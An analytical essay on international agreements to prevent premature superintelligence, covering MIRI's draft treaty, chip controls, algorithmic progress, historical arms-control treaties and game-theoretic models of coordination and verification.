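A pause can last only until developers outside it catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next-closest actor would probably need a couple of years. Adding China therefore roughly quadruples the time, but MIRI thinks safety research needs far longer.

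Outsiders can also cause an agreement to collapse before they catch up. MIRI expects that some members may abandon the agreement and race as well if they see an outsider rushing towards superintelligence and doubt that they can stop it.

### The MIRI agreement

MIRI proposes a treaty that a few well-chosen states could enforce on everyone else. The draft, first published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed limit. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

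The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially make up its Executive Council. MIRI expects them to bring in nearly everyone else, because most countries with many advanced chips depend on one or both of them for trade and technology. Their membership helps meet the sufficiency test, because they are the two most advanced potential outsiders, and the participation test, because it gives other states a strong reason to join. But the council decides by consensus, even on whether to inspect a suspected site at short notice, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the draft, the two would rely on their own intelligence services to watch each other.

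Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status could keep it from signing a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), even though it isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They propose a similar arrangement for chips. A state can therefore adopt a protocol without joining the treaty that contains it.

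Control of the chip supply chain helps meet the sufficiency test. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print these chips' finest features. Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips and outsiders normally could not. Even members would need the council's unanimous approval to buy chipmaking equipment, because a member with its own factories could leave and keep producing chips.

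Members would also have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. This is mainly for the compliance test, but it also prevents outsiders from secretly renting members' chips over the internet. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At that rate, an outsider with 1,000 H100s in one modest data centre could reach it in twelve days and then go beyond it, which the treaty forbids members to do.

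For that reason, the coalition has to find chips that companies have already sold as well as stop new sales. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider that can't replace them will lose capacity, but too slowly to do much about a two-week training run.

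The duties not to assist apply to people as well as governments. Members must forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise enable banned research anywhere. A company that moved its laboratory to an outsider would break the law at home, and a researcher who followed it would risk arrest. These duties help meet the compliance test by deterring companies from moving banned research abroad, and the sufficiency test by keeping skills away from outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. The coalition would also offer former AI developers paid work on safer research, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994. Such offers make it more expensive for an outsider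 to hire them.

Joining also brings benefits, which help meet the participation test. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with technology and costs. The founders would do much of the early monitoring, so a small country that joined later would pay less. Outsiders would lose access to chips and face trade penalties like those in the ten-actor example.

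A member accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If credible evidence shows that any state is trying to build superintelligence, members should normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member can act without the council's permission, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The threat of these measures helps meet the compliance test when it deters members and the sufficiency test when it stops outsiders.

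A state that withdraws has to give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it complies, it gains no lead by leaving. But a state that leaves in order to race has a strong reason to keep its chips, and the agreement can't force it to hand them over. The requirement would still be useful, because a refusal would reveal the state's intentions while the other members could still respond.

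### Buying restraint with technology

A leading state could also reward an outsider for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a deal between two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, either state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery that increases its income or cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery may also turn out to be transformative AI, in which case the state that made it wins the race and gains from then on, while the other loses.

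Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both stop cooperating for good, which usually means a race.

The laggard gets technology without paying for research, but gives up its chance of winning. The leader is certain to win and faces fewer failures, but has to share the income from its older discoveries. A wider gap makes the laggard more eager for a deal, because it gives up little by not racing, and makes the leader more reluctant to share, because it has little to fear from a race.

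In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research produces a discovery 40 percent of the time, each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative, and the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it.

| Gap, in discoveries | Does the laggard accept? | Does the leader accept? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

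If losing is only as bad as winning is good, the laggard accepts a deal however far behind it is, but the leader never does. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible, because they give the leader a reason to fear a race even when it is well ahead.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when discoveries are frequent, transformative AI is probably far off, the stakes are high, and ordinary discoveries are moderately profitable. If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard either gives up on its own or accepts a deal, which the leader offers to avoid the laggard's accidents. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, both states race however large the gap is.

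Sharing technology with a laggard can stop it from racing in some cases where paying it fails, while in other cases only money works. Money can fail because a laggard that takes it and does no research falls further behind, until the leader no longer has to fear it and stops paying. The laggard can see this coming, so it races from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

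The deal can also hold without verification. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard has no reason to cheat if transformative AI is probably distant or if failures are likely or damaging, since it gets the leader's older discoveries anyway. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. This works for some parameter values, but the deal can collapse if the leader happens to have nothing new to share when a transfer is due. In each version, only one state can't see what the other is doing, so the results don't show that a deal would hold if neither could.

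The deal has a large gap as a safety protocol because the leader keeps developing AI. It can pass the participation test and sometimes the compliance test, but it reduces the danger only by removing one of two developers. In Gan's calibration, a leader with no rival still had a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it developed AI at full speed.

A coalition that had halted its own work would have few new discoveries to share. MIRI's offer of supervised computing is more like a revocable incentive, since members could switch it off once the recipient was too far behind to threaten a race. A state worried about losing access would want another guarantee, such as a vote in the coalition, but the draft initially gives council votes only to the two founders.

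### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began as an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. By the end of 1966, they had agreed to ban transfers of weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged several of these states capable of building a weapon within a decade. From late 1967, the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

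Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. The superpowers made concessions because some states were close to having a weapon, and most of the others accepted them because they weren't too close. Nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so.

How much the treaty contributed is uncertain, since many states also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. In studies that Stafford and Trager review, states that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, while joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. The second finding may partly reflect who joined, because a state that never wanted a weapon can easily renounce it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing dispute over whether the system has done more harm than good.

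Nuclear supplier controls give better evidence that benefits can attract members. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require states to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving nuclear help, and some states joined for that reason. Before then, the United States had been willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave them less reason to join. Access to supervised chips would be a similarly weak incentive if outsiders could still buy chips elsewhere.

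India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew, and tested a weapon in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, which MIRI's post on outsiders calls "crippling", but North Korea kept its weapons. The notes to MIRI's draft acknowledge that the consequences weren't enough to stop it.

Iran remained a party, and other states used almost every measure on MIRI's list against it. In 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, then lifted most of them when Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran expanded its enrichment again. In June 2025, Israel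 bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar.

Sanctions achieved most when Iran could get them lifted by accepting limits, and that success depended on the other side keeping its word. North Korea valued its weapons more than the trade it lost. Sabotage destroyed equipment but did not end Iran's programme, which Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb in open war 15 years later. A coalition that relied on sabotage to enforce a halt lasting decades would have to repeat it many times, against a target that learned from each attack.

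The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it didn't stop four more states from getting them after the original five. That record might pass the sufficiency test for nuclear weapons, since a regime that allowed one extra nuclear state each decade could still be a success. An AI agreement with the same record would fail the test if MIRI is right that a single outsider with superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war.

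MIRI's proposal would be fairer in one respect, because it would also bind the founders. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) stresses that nonproliferation normally keeps a technology out of the wrong hands, while this agreement would stop everyone from creating superintelligence. Other states couldn't complain that the founders were reserving it for themselves, though they might still object to the founders' vetoes.

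### Chips made outside the coalition

Denying chips works only if outsiders can't make their own. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that American export controls have seriously limited Chinese AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The paper cites an analysis of Nvidia's plans and those of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China couldn't obtain EUV machines or make advanced memory in large quantities, despite years of state investment that began before the controls.

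Even so, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese laboratories also used American chips obtained through loopholes, and Anthropic accuses them of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. So the controls greatly reduced China's domestic chip supply without producing a correspondingly large American lead.

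This weakens the case for export controls as a substitute for Chinese membership, but not necessarily the case for MIRI's agreement. If China joined, the remaining outsiders would have neither its chip industry nor the American one, and no new frontier advances to copy. If China stayed out, the members would face a state with its own factories, many existing chips and excellent researchers, and controls could slow it but probably not stop it.

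The number of chips outside any agreement is also growing. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, rather than their share, because a small share of a huge stock may still be enough for a large training run. Smuggled chips leave few records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it starts. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, thinks new production is much easier to track than chips already in use, since new ways of making advanced chips have taken decades to mature.

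He recommends that governments restrict direct sales to small buyers and offer them remote access to large data centres instead. Buyers could still use AI, and the chips would stay where a future coalition could find them. Governments could do this before agreeing on any halt, and the coalition could later withhold remote access from outsiders.

### When less compute is enough

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so an outsider may eventually need very few chips. Older research estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60, using models from 2023 to 2025.

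Suppose some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today. The table uses Scher and colleagues' figures for the H100 to show how long it would be before an outsider could reach it with a one-year training run.

| Annual reduction in compute needed | With 16 chips | With 100 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 3.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 times | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 5 months |
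| 60 times | 1.3 years | 10 months | 3 months |

If a coalition tracked every cluster of more than 16 chips, unmonitored hardware would be enough after little more than a year at the fastest rate and almost five years at the slowest, which is still far short of decades. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips, although it calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea".

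However, the historical rates may not apply to outsiders during a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. An outsider with few chips would gain less from innovations like these. Anthropic adds that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and therefore compute.

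MIRI's higher estimate also measures catching up to a capability that others already have. During a halt, outsiders could still catch up with existing models, but after that they would probably slow down, like Gan's follower.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and that some estimates could change almost tenfold under different assumptions. If data is the main cause, a chip shortage may protect the coalition less, because an outsider could copy a good dataset much more easily than build a data centre.

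Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Steady progress would give a coalition time to lower its limits, but a jump like that in an outsider's laboratory might come without warning. The draft lets the director of the coalition's technical body lower the limits immediately for up to 30 days without the council's approval. That power would help only if the director knew about the discovery, and the coalition would have to back it with force against an outsider.

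### The danger of starting a war

MIRI thinks deterrence alone can't prevent superintelligence, because some powerful actors would accept any risk for the wealth and power it seems to offer. The coalition would have to make their projects impossible, by force if necessary. Under the draft, members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression and not to retaliate for it. An outsider has made no such promise, and could respond as Iran did if members bombed its data centres.

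The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. Those limits are below the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's draft gives for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025. A state that trained a similar model for its hospitals could be accused of threatening human survival. The draft requires members to act proportionately and to try other measures first, except in emergencies, but each member judges for itself what counts as an emergency. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but give members less time to respond to a real attempt.

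Members may also be unwilling to carry out their threats. MIRI describes a plausible future in which one founding member is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other only has doubts about building it. The first might risk a war to stop an outsider when the second would not, and an outsider that noticed this could keep going in the hope that the coalition would split.

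Hostility may make an outsider more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a laggard avoids using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or if the laggard isn't very capable. Denying chips to an outsider helps limit its capability, but threatening it may increase hostility. If threats make a capable outsider too hostile, neither condition would hold.

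Coercion is therefore most useful against weak states that depend on trade with the members, and least useful against China or the United States, should either stay out. Both have nuclear weapons, and Barnett warns that a war between them would prevent negotiations and increase the pressure on each to build more advanced AI. Members could still deny either country chips or offer it technology, but bombing its data centres would itself risk a catastrophe.

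## When a protocol needs everyone

Members of a protocol can keep chips from a weak outsider, but they have few safe ways to stop a strong one. This matters most for dangers where a single actor can undo the restraint of all the others. For other dangers, each actor that holds back makes everyone a little safer, so a protocol with gaps is still worth having. The actors in this section may be companies or states, except in the treaties, where they are states. The numbers from models and worked examples are again illustrations, not forecasts.

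### Sum, weakest effort and best effort

Economists classify shared benefits by how individual efforts combine. *Why cooperate*, Barrett's 2007 book on benefits that reach every country, has separate chapters on those that depend on the sum of efforts, the weakest effort and the best effort. Climate policy depends mostly on the sum, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest effort, because the disease could spread again from any country where it survived. Deflecting an asteroid would depend on the best effort, because one successful mission would protect everyone.

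AI involves three kinds of danger, which an analyst can tell apart by supposing that one actor does nothing while all the others do their part. If the result is slightly worse, the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. If the others' work is wasted, it depends on the weakest effort. If the result is the same as long as someone capable is still working, it depends on the best effort.

| What decides the outcome | AI example | Effect of one idle actor |
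|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Competitive pressure to cut corners | Some pressure remains |
| Weakest effort | Loss of control that any developer could cause | The danger may remain as great as before |
| Best effort | Safety research that everyone can use | None, if another actor does the research |

MIRI puts loss of control in the weakest-effort class. It argues that one incautious project outside its proposed treaty would cancel the caution and sacrifice of every member. This argument assumes that nobody else could contain the system that project built.

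The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. Each competitor that accepts the same delay removes part of that risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that add to a shared hazard while competing for a commercial prize. If all three race, each puts half its compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three followed a rule that served their joint interest, the probability would fall to 6 percent. If only one follows the rule, its rivals cut capability research from 50 to just 35 percent of their compute, and the probability falls to 57 percent. Adoption by a third of the laboratories thus achieves 27 percent of the reduction from full adoption, even though the other two also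 cut back somewhat.

The share is below a third because the probability of catastrophe doesn't rise in proportion to the sum of the laboratories' hazards. Removing one source of danger changes the outcome less often when other laboratories are likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. On Gan's figures, if the rivals didn't respond at all, the probability would fall from 75 to 61 percent when the first laboratory adopted the rule, to 40 percent with the second, and to 6 percent with the third. The last to join would reduce the probability by more than twice as much as the first.

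Safety research has the opposite problem, because actors may leave it to one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that developers probably do too little of it, since they pay the full cost in advance and others share the benefit. It recommends public grants, and suggests that compulsory insurance could also make companies fund the research jointly. Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* support the general pattern. They strongly confirmed the predictions that people would leave the work to others least when the weakest effort counted and most when the best effort did. When the weakest effort counts, a person who skimps reduces what everyone gets, including themselves.

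One developer's discovery of a safety method could help all the others, but the method protects the world from loss of control only if every developer that needs it uses it. Racing can also delay discovery, because it shortens the time that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want for work on each generation of systems. One well-funded laboratory may not be able to make up for that lost time while its competitors race.

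### One reckless actor among many

Suppose each of ten actors independently has a 5 percent chance of going ahead recklessly. The chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. With n actors and an individual chance p, the chance of at least one reckless actor is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The next table applies the formula to a protocol that completely removes the danger from its members and doesn't affect anyone else.

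| Chance that each unrestrained actor is reckless | No members | Five of ten join | Nine of ten join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| 20% | 89% | 67% | 20% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 50% |

One reckless actor is enough for a catastrophe in every row, but only the bottom row looks like a problem that needs everyone. Five members achieve 44 percent of what ten would when each actor is unlikely to be reckless, which is close to the half they would achieve if every member added the same benefit. That share falls to 3 percent when each actor has an even chance of being reckless. An analyst therefore needs to know how dangerous a typical outsider is, as well as whether one could cause the catastrophe, because a protocol may keep most of its value despite a group of cautious outsiders but lose nearly all of it to a single determined one.

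The estimate also depends on the assumption that actors fail independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one did would be closer to 5 percent than to 40. If they used different tests and methods, they would be less likely to fail together, but it would be more likely that at least one failed.

### The unilateralist's curse

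People can act recklessly without being greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group whose members all care only about the common good. Each member can take an action alone that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. The action is therefore taken if even the most optimistic member favours it. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody will wrongly expect a harmful action to be beneficial. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

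In this model, the action has a true value V, and each agent's estimate equals V plus a random error that averages zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an agent correctly rejects a harmful action with probability F(−V), and at least one of N agents wrongly accepts it with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then wrongly accepts the action 16 percent of the time, at least one of four agents does so about half the time, and at least one of ten does so 82 percent of the time.

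For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting that a few would do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Agents can correct for the curse even if they can't communicate. Each has to judge its estimate as if everyone else had reached a more pessimistic one, because its decision matters only in that case. In a version of the model where the true value varies as much as the errors do, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend sharing evidence before anyone acts, though they warn that well-informed people often still disagree.

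*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the argument to AI. It argues that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. This is a problem for a protocol that relies on penalties. A company that sincerely believes its next system is safe and will cure many diseases may accept a heavy fine and believe it is helping the other members. Members can address that disagreement more directly by agreeing, before anyone builds a system, on a shared rule for deciding when it is safe enough.

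*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to every bold decision, but it is weaker evidence about an action that could kill everyone, because nobody would have survived such a mistake to record it.

The curse also works in reverse. When every member of a group has to agree before something good can happen, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if all signatories ratify it. If a protocol needs everyone, any actor can therefore prevent it from starting or ruin it afterwards.

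### All or nothing

Suppose again that there are ten identical actors, and that holding back lowers an actor's payoff by 3.5. Each now gets a benefit of 6 if all ten hold back, and nothing otherwise. When all ten comply, each ends up with 6 − 3.5, or 2.5. An actor that left would avoid the 3.5 loss but forgo the 6, ending up with 0. No actor therefore gains by leaving, whereas a coalition of ten was unstable when each actor's restraint added separately to the benefit.

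A protocol that fails completely after one breach is thus stable in a way that a more robust one isn't. No party can free ride, because the benefits end for everyone when one party stops complying. The example passes the participation test without trade penalties and the compliance test without punishment for cheating.

Universal racing is also an equilibrium. If an actor expects anyone else to race, holding back lowers its payoff by 3.5 and achieves nothing. If it assigns probability q to all nine others complying, holding back has an expected payoff of 6q − 3.5, compared with 0 for racing. The actor should therefore hold back only if q is at least 3.5/6, or about 58 percent.

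That standard is demanding for nine independent actors. If each complies with probability r, all nine comply with probability r⁹, which reaches 58 percent only when r is about 94 percent.

| Chance that each other actor complies | Chance that all nine do | Average payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | −1.2 |
| 94.2% | 58% | 0 |
| 98% | 83% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 91% | 2.0 |

Even if each of the other actors is 90 percent likely to comply, restraint is still a bad bet. With three actors, 76 percent reliability would be enough, but with twenty it would take 97 percent. One doubtful member can also be enough to make racing rational. If eight of the others are certain to comply but the ninth is as likely to cheat as not, q is 50 percent, which is too low to justify restraint.

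Doubt can also spread. An actor that trusts the other nine completely may still expect one of them to be less trusting and race as a precaution, which gives it a reason to race too. Each member therefore needs to know that the others are reliable and that they trust the rest of the group.

### When the stability disappears

The example assumes that a breach ruins the actor that commits it. Suppose instead that an actor expects to gain g from racing, whatever the others do. It holds back only if q is at least (3.5 + g)/6. A gain of 1 raises the required q to 75 percent, or 97 percent for each of the others. At a gain above 2.5, no value of q is enough, because the actor expects to do better by racing than it would if everyone held back. A developer that is confident it can control its own system may expect a gain of that size, even if everyone else thinks it is wrong.

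The actors must also believe that everyone is needed. Suppose an actor is sure that the other nine will comply but assigns probability w to nine being enough. Holding back still gives it 2.5 and racing gives it 6w on average, so it will leave if w is above about 42 percent. Ten actors who reason this way may all leave, each relying on the other nine.

Climate research describes the same problem. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that if countries knew the level of warming that would cause a catastrophe, large emitters would have a reason to stay below it once they were confident that enough others would. Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. In laboratory experiments, *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) found that this uncertainty was especially harmful when the outcome depended on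 the lowest contribution, because nobody else could make up for it.

Some uncertainty may be tolerable. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* compares two sets of experiments and suggests that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10 and 30 percent of the threshold before groups cooperate. Even then, the groups did not reliably choose the amount that would have made them safe. AI developers are far less certain about which capability would be catastrophic, or how many of them could reach it. Research that confirmed the danger and narrowed these estimates could strengthen a protocol without any change to its terms.

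### How inspections supply the belief

As in any stag hunt, verification here only has to reassure members about one another, and even imperfect checks can do that.

Suppose members initially think each of the others is 90 percent likely to comply, and an inspection catches a cheat with probability d without ever accusing an honest member. By Bayes' rule, a clean report raises the estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1(1 − d)). Reaching the required 94.2 percent takes a d of only 45 percent. Less trust at the start requires better inspections:

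| Initial belief that each member complies | Required chance of catching a cheat |
|---|---|
| 90% | 45% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 94% |

Actors that nearly trust one another can therefore rely on an inspection that misses more than half of all cheats, while rivals that expect the worst would need one that misses almost nothing. The table's figures also apply only if all nine inspections come back clean and everyone sees the results, since a secret report reassures only the member that receives it.

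Timing also affects how much trust a protocol needs. If members must make the whole sacrifice before any inspection, they risk 3.5. If they instead restrain themselves in stages, and inspectors would reliably expose any cheating after the first fifth of the sacrifice, each member risks only 0.7 for a chance at 2.5. A member should then start if it thinks the chance that all nine will comply is at least 0.7/(0.7 + 2.5), or 22 percent, which requires each to be 84 percent reliable. Actors who would refuse a long pause might therefore accept a short trial pause with inspections.

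Letting actors decline openly can help too. If the protocol starts only when all ten have joined, a pessimist can refuse without losing anything, and the others learn of the refusal before they have held back. *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration* analyses groups whose members can choose not to take part. At the highest threshold it considers, joining and then defecting is never a player's best choice, whatever the player believes about the others. Pessimists stay out, and those who join intend to cooperate. In a protocol that needs everyone, one refusal still prevents an agreement, but the other nine actors don't hold back in vain.

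Members also have good reason to help the one that finds compliance hardest. If the tenth actor gave up 8 by holding back, instead of 3.5, complying would leave it 2 worse off. The other nine would each gain 2.5, so they could make up its loss by giving it about 0.22 each. Rich countries helped pay for smallpox vaccination in poorer ones for a similar reason, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. But the tenth actor may notice that the others can't succeed without it and demand most of their gain.

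### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, lets any one of 44 states keep it from taking effect. It forbids all nuclear explosions. Under the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), parties must also refrain from encouraging or taking part in anyone else's explosions. The treaty can take effect only 180 days after all 44 states have ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026).

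By the summer of 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, an announcement by CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty. The treaty was still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature, because it lacked ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying, that India, Pakistan and North Korea had done neither, and that Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023.

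Even a small risk of refusal becomes serious when 44 states have a veto. If each had independently been 98 percent likely to ratify, there would still have been a 59 percent chance that at least one would refuse. Actual refusals aren't independent, and some reflect national interests rather than random misjudgements. If a state ratifies while eight others hold out, the treaty still doesn't take effect, so each state loses little by waiting for the others.

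Yet countries have mostly refrained from nuclear testing. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the last three decades. The organisation's network for detecting explosions has 307 certified facilities and can operate before the treaty takes effect, though on-site inspections must wait until it does. The restraint on testing may be fragile. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

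Restraint in nuclear testing turned out not to need everyone. North Korea's tests made the world more dangerous, but others still benefited from not testing. The negotiators applied an all-or-nothing rule to a problem where partial restraint was valuable, and the rule has kept inspections from starting. Such a rule suits an AI protocol only if the members' restraint would be worthless without every actor on the list. Otherwise, a threshold that leaves out a few actors will put useful restraint into effect sooner.

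### The biological and chemical weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that joining a treaty does not guarantee compliance when there is no verification. It took effect in 1975 and now has about 190 members, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that administered the treaty's membership records, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it.

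Other governments had only fragments of evidence. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Members later negotiated a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets.

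The treaty survived, partly because some members' restraint didn't depend on the Soviet Union's. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In the all-or-nothing example, by contrast, members that discovered such a programme would abandon their own restraint. If they didn't discover it, they would continue their restraint even though it no longer protected them.

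The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks. It needed ratification by any 65 states, so no single state could block it, and it took effect in 1997. Its 193 members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and the treaty's organisation in The Hague inspects them. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes. The treaty also restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

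Even so, members have violated it. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after it joined, and the members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

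Inspecting what a state declares is easier than finding what it hides. The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, and this right can't reassure anyone if members are unwilling to use it.

| Treaty | Members | Checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | 179 ratifications | Sensor network, with on-site inspections only after entry into force | Not in force, but very few tests |
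| Biological weapons | About 190 | No inspectors | A vast secret programme |
| Chemical weapons | 193 | Declarations and inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some use |

Most states complied with the chemical treaty, and the world is safer for it. That is a good result when the danger depends on the sum of all states' efforts, but the same record would be a failure if one secret AI project could cause a global catastrophe. These treaties suggest that near-universal membership is a realistic goal, but they give little reason to expect a protocol with nearly 200 members to work perfectly. An AI protocol would have a better chance if only a few actors could do the restricted work.

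### How many actors count

Few actors can train the most advanced AI today, mainly because training it takes so many chips. If only the most capable systems were dangerous, a protocol that needs everyone would need only those actors. It is hard for one actor to reach 94 percent confidence in each of nine others, but two or three governments can study one another closely and threaten a specific response.

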